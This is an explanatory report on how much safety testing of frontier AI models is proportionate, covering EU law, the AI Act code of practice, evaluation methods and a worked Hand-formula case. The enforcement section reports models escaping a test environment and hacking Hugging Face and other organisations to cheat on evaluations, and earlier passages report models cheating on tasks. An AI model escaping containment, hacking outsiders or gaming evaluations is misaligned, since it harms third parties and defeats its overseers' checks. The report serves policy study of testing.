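# Proportionate safety testing of frontier AI models when the worst harms are rare and extreme

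## The question: how much testing is enough

Proportionate safety testing means matching the effort spent on testing an AI model to the risk the model poses. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at their time, such as those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before and after release, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Testing effort means the money, computing power, expert time and model access that evaluations require, plus any delay to the release.

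Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, found the Act rather vague on what this means in practice. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent work on evidence-based AI policy leaves open how much evaluation effort a regulator can legally justify.

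The gap is hard to fill because the harms at stake are rare and extreme. A developer that tests pays a known sum now to reduce the chance of a disaster, such as an engineered epidemic, that would be vast but would probably never have happened anyway. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, however much the company tests. When nothing does, nobody can tell whether thorough testing prevented anything, and saving money by barely testing looks sensible in hindsight even if it was reckless.

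### What testing consists of

The simplest evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and human experts average about 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the *System Card* on capabilities and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model in September 2026. Benchmarks can also measure a model's behaviour and safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the security company Gray Swan publishes its own test results, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks and that its safeguards against chemical misuse had a 5.7% chance of breaking within one attempt. Rerunning an existing benchmark takes little work, so developers repeat the same ones on many versions of a model during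 training.

In task-based tests, evaluators give the model tools and a long job. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes one in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers, and it beat the published baselines in some cases. Results like this depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Refusals also make results harder to interpret, because when a model declines a task, evaluators learn little about whether it could do it. Anthropic therefore did much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1 on a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training against harmful requests.

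Red-teaming is more open-ended. Specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. Anthropic's biology experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, and their median score was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With panels this small, one reviewer can change the result substantially.

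Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what people worry about, because they compare what people achieve with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices worked in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and their tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of three quarters in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate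 steps. But models of that period already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone would have led people to expect a bigger effect.

A trial like this is also expensive and slow. Full attendance at its 39 four-hour sessions would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time, and the results appeared six months after the last session, which is long compared with the time between generations of models. Testing people only on computer tasks is cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who answered written questions or did coding work. This design avoids the cost of a laboratory but doesn't test manual skill.

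Outside evaluators can run any of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model has already proved comparably safe or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the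 choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Easy tests are becoming less reassuring for the strongest models. Mougan and colleagues note that a model that clearly fails a simplified task will probably fail the real one, so a low score on an easy test is much more informative than a high one. In the system card for its earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the model had reached the ceiling of many of the company's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely on more subjective evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings on Mythos 5.1, concluded that most of Anthropic's case rests on weaknesses that red-teamers found in the model's judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Tests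 of that sort need people who are in short supply, so credibly ruling out a dangerous capability takes more resources as models improve.

### When a test reduces harm

Money spent on an evaluation buys knowledge, but it makes people safer only if the model is dangerous, the test reveals the danger, someone changes a decision as a result (for example, by holding the model back, restricting access or adding safeguards), and the change works.

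SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra found a problem that OpenAI fixed before release. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and one of its tests consisted of requests about ways around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to stop orders for dangerous sequences. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, where previous pre-release versions had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and the model came out on November 17. The filters in the production versions had blocked the requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of defence. That layer matters because attackers can sometimes get past filters, and the developer can switch them off for trusted customers.

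It is hard to say how often this happens. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific fix that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. The count misses fixes that companies made quietly, so the true rate of neglect is probably lower. Even so, nobody can assume that a developer will act on an alarming result.

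It helps to decide in advance what a test result will mean. According to the UK AI Security Institute, government AI institutes agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. CSET explains that the EU code lets companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to define it in advance, so that they cannot adjust it when a release is due. Practice is looser. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report in the exercise had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell below the relevant danger threshold, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have crossed it.

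The same logic can justify testing less. A test does nothing for potential victims if no result would change the release plan, even if it is good science. Anthropic, for example, already treats its recent models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies matching safeguards. Another test of that ability would probably change little. Anthropic has not settled whether a model can replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon, so money spent on testing that is more useful.

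### Tail risk and expected harm

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are very unlikely and very harmful. In AI it has two sources. The first is rare behaviour by the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes severe behaviours that may show up in very few edge cases, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would almost certainly miss that behaviour, while a billion user prompts would contain about ten such prompts. The second source is rare circumstances. A model may reliably give dangerous help, and disaster may still be unlikely because few people have the will, materials and skill to use it.

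Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. It puts frequent small harms and rare large ones on a single scale, and developers use it in their safety arguments. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) is low.

Suppose one technology causes 100 accidents a year, each of which kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. Both cause an expected 100 deaths a year. In most years, the first will cause between 80 and 120 accidents. Its makers can count the deaths, try a remedy and check within a year or two whether it worked. Insurers can price the risk, and the makers can compensate the families. The second technology has a 99% chance of going a century without an accident, so nobody would notice from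 its record if its makers halved or doubled the danger. If the accident did happen, no company could pay for the harm.

People disagree about whether the two deserve equal spending on prevention. The argument for equal spending is that each life counts the same, and a society that spends ten times as much per life on very large disasters will save fewer people with the same budget. The argument against is that a million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further damage that the death count leaves out, and there may be no chance to learn from the mistake. Also, the 100 small accidents have been observed, whereas the 1 in 10,000 is somebody's judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

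"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range. The definition Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A million deaths is 20,000 times that minimum death toll, and a testing budget that suits one event may look absurd for the other.

### Three meanings of "proportionate"

Much of the confusion about proportionate testing comes from the word itself, which people use for at least three different things.

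In EU law, proportionality limits public power. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced in relation to its aim. The rule binds the regulator that demands an evaluation and protects the company from excessive demands. Mougan and colleagues include in the burden both the resources an evaluation takes and its intrusiveness, for instance when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model.

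Accident law governs how much care a person or company owes to people its activity might hurt. It protects those potential victims, and under this standard a precaution is proportionate if a careful developer would have taken it, whether or not a regulator asked for it.

Companies also have their own rules for how much testing to do. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the company may skip uplift trials and other demanding work for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts. Its weakness is that the company itself uses the results of easier tests to decide that the skipped work would not matter.

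The three can require different amounts of testing. A regulator might lack the legal power to demand a very costly test programme, and a court might still find, after a disaster, that the developer should have run it. A company could follow its own rule fully and satisfy neither the regulator nor the court. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU code mentioned above, contains a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks". Companies sign the code as a description of what they will do, and regulators accept adherence to it as evidence of compliance, so "proportionality" refers to both a limit on public power and a standard of conduct for companies.

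### A worked case

A hypothetical release lets us compare what different views of proportionality would require. All the figures are invented for illustration.

A developer is about to release a frontier model that may contribute to an event that kills 1 million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. Nobody knows *p*, the probability of the event if the developer releases the model without testing. Informed estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand, so the expected harm of releasing it untested is between $10 million and $10 billion.

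The developer can choose among three testing programmes. They differ in cost and in sensitivity, which is the chance that a programme flags a dangerous model.

| Programme | Cost | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 0.2 million dollars | 10% |
| Standard | 5 million dollars | 50% |
| Deep | 100 million dollars, delay included | 80% |

Light testing might be a run of existing benchmarks. Standard testing would add task-based tests and some red-teaming, and deep testing would add uplift trials and several weeks of work by outside evaluators. Returns diminish quickly. Standard testing costs 25 times as much as light testing and adds 40 percentage points of sensitivity, while deep testing costs 20 times as much as standard testing and adds another 30 points.

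When a programme catches the danger, the developer adds safeguards that remove 80% of the risk. Otherwise, the developer releases the model with the risk unchanged. The number *p* combines the chance that the model is dangerous with the chance that, if it is, the danger leads to a disaster. Testing gives information only about the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, the case leaves out the costs of safeguards and of flagging harmless models, both of which would count against testing. It also assumes that the developer always acts on a warning, which is generous given the Belfer Center's figures.

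### The competing readings

Four readings of "proportionate" compete to settle which programme the developer should run.

The cost-benefit reading comes from the Hand formula in American negligence law. Under this reading, the developer is at fault if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

British safety law sets a stricter standard, gross disproportion, which requires the developer to take a precaution unless its cost greatly exceeds its safety benefit.

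On the precautionary reading, because *p* is unknown, authorities may require protective measures before anyone has shown scientifically that the risk is real.

Under the capability-threshold reading, the developer tests every model lightly and tests a model more thoroughly once it reaches a defined level of ability. This doesn't require a numerical estimate of *p*.

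## What EU law requires of a proportionate evaluation

EU law already has a test of proportionality that binds a European regulator, so it cannot choose freely among these four readings. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union bars the EU's institutions from going further than necessary to achieve the aims of the treaties. This limits what the European Commission can demand of developers, whose own duties come from the AI Act and, for those that sign it, the code of practice.

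### The three-step test

The best-known statement of the proportionality test is in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Lawyers call it *Fedesa*, after an industry federation that joined several companies in challenging a ban on the use of five hormones in livestock. The European Community, as the EU then was, had imposed the ban in 1988.

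A measure must first be suitable, meaning it can achieve a legitimate aim. The challengers argued that nobody could enforce the ban in practice and that it would create a dangerous black market. The judges answered that inspectors had methods besides testing meat, and that a partial ban might not have prevented a black market either.

A measure must also be necessary, so if several would work, the authority has to choose the least onerous. The challengers proposed giving consumers information and advice instead of a ban. The judges held that the Council, the body of national ministers that passed the ban, was entitled to think that information and labels would not remove the barriers to trade between countries with different hormone rules.

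Finally, the measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims. The companies pointed to their considerable financial losses. The Court of Justice answered in one sentence that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses for certain traders. It did not estimate the losses or the benefit to health.

Suppose the Commission ordered the developer in the worked case to run the deep programme. Suitability would be easy to show, since deep testing catches 80% of dangerous models. To show that the order is unnecessary, the developer would have to identify a cheaper programme that works as well. Standard testing costs a twentieth as much but catches only 50%, so it doesn't qualify. But if the Commission's stated aim were to catch at least half of dangerous models, standard testing would achieve it and the deep programme would be unnecessary. An authority can therefore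 settle much of the necessity question when it decides how much safety to aim for.

The remaining step is balancing. Deep testing catches 80% of dangerous models, and the safeguards then remove 80% of the risk, so together they reduce expected harm by 64%. That reduction is worth $6.4 million if *p* is 1 in a million and $6.4 billion if *p* is 1 in a thousand. The order costs $100 million, which is about 16 times the value of the harm it prevents under the first estimate and 1/64 of that value under the second. A judge cannot determine from the three steps which estimate of *p* to use.

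### How closely judges check

In *Fedesa*, the Court of Justice held that it could strike down the EU's ban on certain hormones in livestock farming only if the ban was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, because the treaty had given the Council political responsibility for agriculture. The companies challenging the ban said that scientific evidence showed the hormones to be safe. The court declined to investigate, since national authorities disagreed about the danger and the Council could respond to that disagreement with a ban. A developer that challenged the AI Act's testing rules by arguing that nobody has proved the risk would face the same difficulty.

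According to Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, lawyers have criticized this restraint since the 1990s, complaining that the court neglects the balancing step and protects individual rights too weakly. The complaint is reasonable for testing rules, because judges who ask only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate could uphold a testing requirement that costs several times its benefit.

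An order to a single company differs from a general ban, and *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991) is a closer guide to it. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope, which was exempt from customs duty only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The Commission decided that Philips did. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs room for its own judgement when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations, but held that this makes procedural rights even more important. The Commission must examine the case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned put their side, and give adequate reasons.

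The Commission had met none of these requirements. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other source of information about the equipment. Nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant chemistry and biology or had consulted anyone who did. The university never had a chance to address them, although it knew best what its research needed. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court of Justice declared the later decision invalid without ruling on whether the Philips microscope was equivalent.

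Mougan and colleagues cite this judgment, along with rulings from 2015 and 2018, as authority for regulators' discretion over AI evaluations. The outcome also shows that this discretion depends on how the regulator reaches its decision. A court would probably let the Commission choose between standard and deep testing if the Commission had consulted people who understood both the biology and the model, heard the developer, and explained why the extra 30 points of sensitivity were worth $95 million. If the Commission had reused its reasons from an order about last year's model, it could lose even if deep testing was the right choice.

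### What the AI Act adds

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article doesn't specify a budget, number of hours or detection rate, so a company can't tell from it whether standard testing is enough.

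Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It doesn't require multiplying the two, which would give expected harm. The Act therefore leaves open whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths deserves the same effort as 100 separate accidents that each kill one person. A regulator who gives extra weight to very large disasters is still combining probability with severity, as the definition requires.

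Under Article 56(2)(d), the code of practice should cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, and these must be proportionate to the risks, taking their severity and probability into account. This test compares effort with risk, so a graver risk is a reason to do more. The test in *Fedesa* instead compared the burden of a measure with its aim, and a company could use it only to argue for doing less.

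### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code's safety and security part, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an accompanying statement, the lead experts say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years. They urged the Commission to limit the duties to frontier models. Otherwise, companies would have to put many ordinary models through tests designed for the most capable ones.

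The chapter opens with principles that signatories recognise. Under the proportionality principle, the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail in documents and reports, should match the systemic risk at each point in a model's life, and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The precautionary principle has an important role where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only practical consequence given in the recital is that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

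The recital on managing risk over a model's lifetime sets a stricter rule. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The exception makes sense for weak models, since a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses doesn't need an eight-week laboratory trial. It helps much less at the frontier, because a clean result from light testing rules out very little when, as in the worked case, such testing misses nine out of ten dangerous models.

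Companies must then estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give the estimate in numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Words are easier to defend when there is little evidence, but for tail risks they hide the most important disagreement, because "unlikely" covers both 1 in a thousand and 1 in a million, a thousandfold difference in expected harm.

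To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company compares it with criteria that it has set itself, usually levels of capability. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, an allowance for error between the measured risk and the acceptable level. The code sets no minimum size for the margin, but the margin must account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the test, that evaluators failed to draw out its full ability, or that users get around the safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. This is sensible for frequent harms, but no such record exists for disasters that have never happened.

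Some models get lighter treatment. A company may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if three conditions hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from increases too small to matter.
- No other known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

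The company can then skip outside evaluators for that risk, and it has fewer duties to give independent researchers access after release. This avoids much repeated work on minor versions. The comparison is weaker for tail risk, since two models can have the same benchmark scores while one complies with a forbidden request once in a hundred million prompts. The reference model also may not have gone through the code's full assessment. It qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, provided the company knows it well enough and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But a new frontier model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it will usually beat the reference model on the benchmarks.

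Appendix 3 has the code's most concrete figure for testing effort. It requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most systemic risks and methods. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 16 weekdays before its release. This may still have been enough time, because the figure is only an example and evaluators can reuse tests from earlier models. Twenty business days is enough for a good deal of task-based testing and red-teaming, but not for a new trial like the human uplift trial described earlier, which ran for eight weeks (about 40 business days) before anyone could analyse the full results.

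The chapter requires evaluators' time, the safety margin and many other things to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition covers the first two steps of the EU proportionality test but omits the balancing step. Taken literally, it lets a signatory object that a test is useless or that a less burdensome one would work as well. If neither is true, the signatory can't object that the test is too burdensome, so deep testing would be hard to refuse in the worked case.

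The literal reading probably goes too far, because the chapter has its own principle of proportionality and the treaty still binds the Commission when it enforces the Act. A company could reintroduce the balancing step by challenging the Commission's demand, but the judges hearing the challenge have tended to leave balancing to the authorities.

### Turning the legal test into a method

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has held workshops on how to apply the three steps to evaluations. Mougan and colleagues published the results in *Science* in February 2026. Nine of the 22 authors worked at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

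They treat suitability as a matter of informational value, or how much an evaluation reveals about the risk. An evaluation has to take account of how people will get access to the model and of the path from its output to actual harm. Four criteria help to judge its value:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it registers meaningful changes in the model's performance, so it is neither so easy that every strong model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
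- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the particular risk.
- **Rigorous:** it follows the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

"Sensitive" has a narrower meaning here than in the worked case, where sensitivity is the chance that a whole programme flags a dangerous model.

A test that meets one criterion well can fall short on another. The laboratory trial with novices was realistic and specific, but so few people finished the core tasks that it could have missed a fairly large effect. Virology quizzes show differences between models much more clearly, but they don't test laboratory work. These weaknesses alone don't make either test unsuitable. Mougan and colleagues leave the required level of each criterion to be decided case by case, with advice from scientists.

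Necessity requires comparing the burdens of evaluations, meaning how intrusive they are and the resources needed to develop and run them. A test that would be excessive for the first company, which has to develop it, may be reasonable for the next one if the first shares it.

One way to compare evaluations is to plot them on a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each method forms a curve, because evaluators can usually learn more from the same method by putting more resources into it, for example by using a larger sample or giving the model better tools. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective with less burden. The evaluations that pass this test make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier.

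All three programmes in the worked case are on the frontier, since each more expensive programme is also more sensitive. A fourth programme that cost $20 million and caught 50% of dangerous models would not be, because standard testing catches just as many for $5 million. The necessity test would rule out the fourth programme and leave the original three.

Real evaluations are harder to rank because no single number measures what they reveal. One test may be better at showing whether a model can plan an attack, and another at showing whether it can carry one out. Mougan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need several measures of informational value, and that when the evidence is incomplete, someone must make a value judgement about which differences matter. If the differences are negligible, only the least burdensome evaluation is necessary.

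The case study concerns an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluation methods, all of which test the model on such flaws in a controlled environment.

| Method | What it offers | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code segments that contain artificially planted flaws, so failure says more than success | Low; self-contained and cheap to run |
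| BountyBench | Comes closer to experts' working conditions, with varied tasks from across an attack | Higher; needs several connected systems and more computing |
| CyberGym | Covers the most flaws, with realistic attacks from start to finish and stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

None of the three methods covers every kind of cyberattack, and all of them leave out codebreaking, for example. The paper still considers them suitable because each is realistic and specific enough for the scenario. All three also pass the necessity test, since each can reach some level of effectiveness at a lower burden than the other two. The suitability and necessity tests therefore eliminate none of the methods, and the choice among them depends on balancing.

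For balancing, the authors suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. This order is reasonable and resembles the approach in the code, under which companies run light evaluations during development and look more closely when the results warrant it. But the case study doesn't give monetary costs or estimate how likely or damaging an attack would be. It is useful for showing how to discard a wasteful test, but it can't show whether CyberGym would be worth its cost.

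### Where the method runs out

The case study also uses a risk that is comparatively easy to test, because evaluators can let a model try to break into a copy of real software and see whether it succeeds. For the most extreme biological harms, such as a model helping somebody start an epidemic, every evaluation has to stop well short of the harm itself, and experts have to use their judgement to assess the remaining steps.

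Mougan and colleagues recommend raising the burden step by step until evaluators are sufficiently confident in their estimate of the risk. They rely heavily on this "adequate" confidence to reconcile proportionality with precaution, but they don't define it, and for tail risk a great deal depends on the definition.

At the top of the worked case's range, *p* is 1 in a thousand. If only a small share of models are dangerous and deep testing finds nothing, about a fifth of the original risk remains, because the programme misses a fifth of dangerous models. That leaves a chance of disaster of about 1 in 5,000 and an expected harm of about $2 billion. The evaluators can stop if adequate confidence means having used the best available method, but if it means a chance of disaster below 1 in a million, even the most expensive programme available falls far short. A regulator could defend either definition,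 but under the second, testing could never justify releasing this model.

There are good reasons not to fix one figure for every model. A regulator should want more confidence about a possible epidemic than about a fault that costs a few companies some money, and better tests will change what is achievable. Mougan and colleagues call weighing information against burden an open challenge and describe the final choice as a normative judgement with a scientific basis. They also want researchers to publish the burden of each new evaluation alongside its effectiveness, which would make evaluations easier to compare.

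In the meantime, the Commission could set a level of confidence in each case and explain it. This would be prudent and helpful after the microscope judgment, because a developer can hardly answer a demand for more testing, and a judge can hardly review it, without knowing what the testing must establish.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information can be enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also interview staff and cut companies off from the EU market (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes,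 illicit imagery and hacking*).

For a developer with a turnover above about $3.3 billion, the maximum fine would exceed the $100 million cost of the deep programme. Whether the prospect of a fine deters superficial testing depends on how likely the Commission is to notice it and prove that it broke the rules. Both tasks require skilled staff.

The AI Office has few staff. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, and a few days later McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 to monitor AI companies. By late September its AI safety unit had only about 40, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. The code's lead drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone, in an accompanying statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.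 A small office will have to rely heavily on what companies report about their own tests, and it may struggle to show the expertise that judges look for when a company challenges a technical decision.

The AI Office first used its powers on August 24, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use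 after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This is a proportionate way to begin, since answering questions costs a company far less than a new round of tests.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. By October the EU was investigating both developers, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests because, according to Uuk, it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code's signatories, however, have agreed to manage systemic risk during development too.

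The method in *Science* also leaves out the burden on outsiders. Mougan and colleagues count the burden of an evaluation on the provider, its infrastructure and its users. Hugging Face was none of these in the incidents, but it was still harmed by somebody else's test. More realistic tests of hacking ability give models more tools and freedom, so the tests that reveal most about a dangerous model may also be the most likely to harm outsiders if containment fails.

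## The cost-benefit reading: negligence law

EU law rules out evaluations that are useless or needlessly burdensome, but it doesn't specify how much safety developers must achieve for the money they spend. Under the cost-benefit reading, which does specify this, a developer should keep adding tests as long as the next dollar spent on testing prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and then stop.

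The best argument for this rule is that money and experts are limited. The few biologists who can judge how much a model helps with dangerous viruses could spend next month on more red-teaming, on better filters, or on a different model that may be more dangerous. If a developer keeps them testing after further tests cost more than the harm they prevent, it could probably protect more people by moving the biologists to other work. If it stops before that point, it leaves people exposed to a danger it could have reduced cheaply.

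Cost-benefit analysis can require extensive precautions against extreme harms, although people often associate it with excuses for doing less. In the worked case, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of $1 billion, which is enough to justify the $100 million programme even though the disaster will almost certainly never happen. Under this rule, anyone who wants less testing has to argue for a lower probability, a smaller loss or a less effective test, and others can check the argument.

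### The Hand formula

The best-known legal version of this rule comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), written for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men working with a tug checked its mooring lines badly, and six barges drifted off together. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

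The companies responsible for the tug were at fault for letting the barges loose. It was harder to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless and so had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. Hand went through a century of decisions and found no general rule on when a barge needs an attendant. He explained that there could be none, because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P times L.

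Hand didn't put any figures into his formula. He observed that in wartime, with short January days and barges constantly moving in and out, somebody was likely to do hasty work on the lines. He weighed that risk against an attendant's need to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, and the owner lost a third of its claim for the sinking. American judges today usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is one account of what that question means.

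An attendant is either on board or not, but testing comes in degrees. Lawyers and economists therefore use a marginal form of the Hand formula, which applies to each additional step of precaution. The developer is at fault for omitting a step if:

extra cost < reduction in probability × loss

### The formula in the worked case

In the worked case, deep testing reduces expected harm by 64%. The same arithmetic gives 40% for standard testing and 8% for light testing. With a loss of $10 trillion, the steps work out as follows:

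- **No testing to light:** the step costs $0.2 million and prevents harm worth 8% × *p* × $10 trillion, or $800 billion × *p*. It pays once *p* exceeds 1 in 4 million.
- **Light to standard:** the extra cost is $4.8 million. The extra reduction is 32 percentage points, worth $3.2 trillion × *p*, so the step pays once *p* exceeds 1.5 in a million.
- **Standard to deep:** the extra cost is $95 million. The extra reduction is 24 points, worth $2.4 trillion × *p*, so the step pays once *p* exceeds about 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 25,000.

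The next table gives the net benefit of each programme, meaning the expected harm it prevents minus its cost, in millions of dollars.

| *p* | Light | Standard | Deep | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | −1 | −93.6 | Light |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.8 | 35 | −36 | Standard |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79.8 | 395 | 540 | Deep |
| 1 in 1,000 | 799.8 | 3,995 | 6,300 | Deep |

Informed estimates of *p* cover this whole range, so the formula can support any of the three programmes until somebody settles on a probability. A later section discusses what to do when nobody can settle on one.

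The marginal form matters because a large programme can look worthwhile as a whole when its last part is not. Suppose *p* is 1 in 50,000. Deep testing then prevents $128 million of expected harm for $100 million, while standard testing prevents $80 million for $5 million. Moving from standard to deep testing therefore costs another $95 million but prevents only $48 million more in expected harm, and the developer would do better to spend that money on something else.

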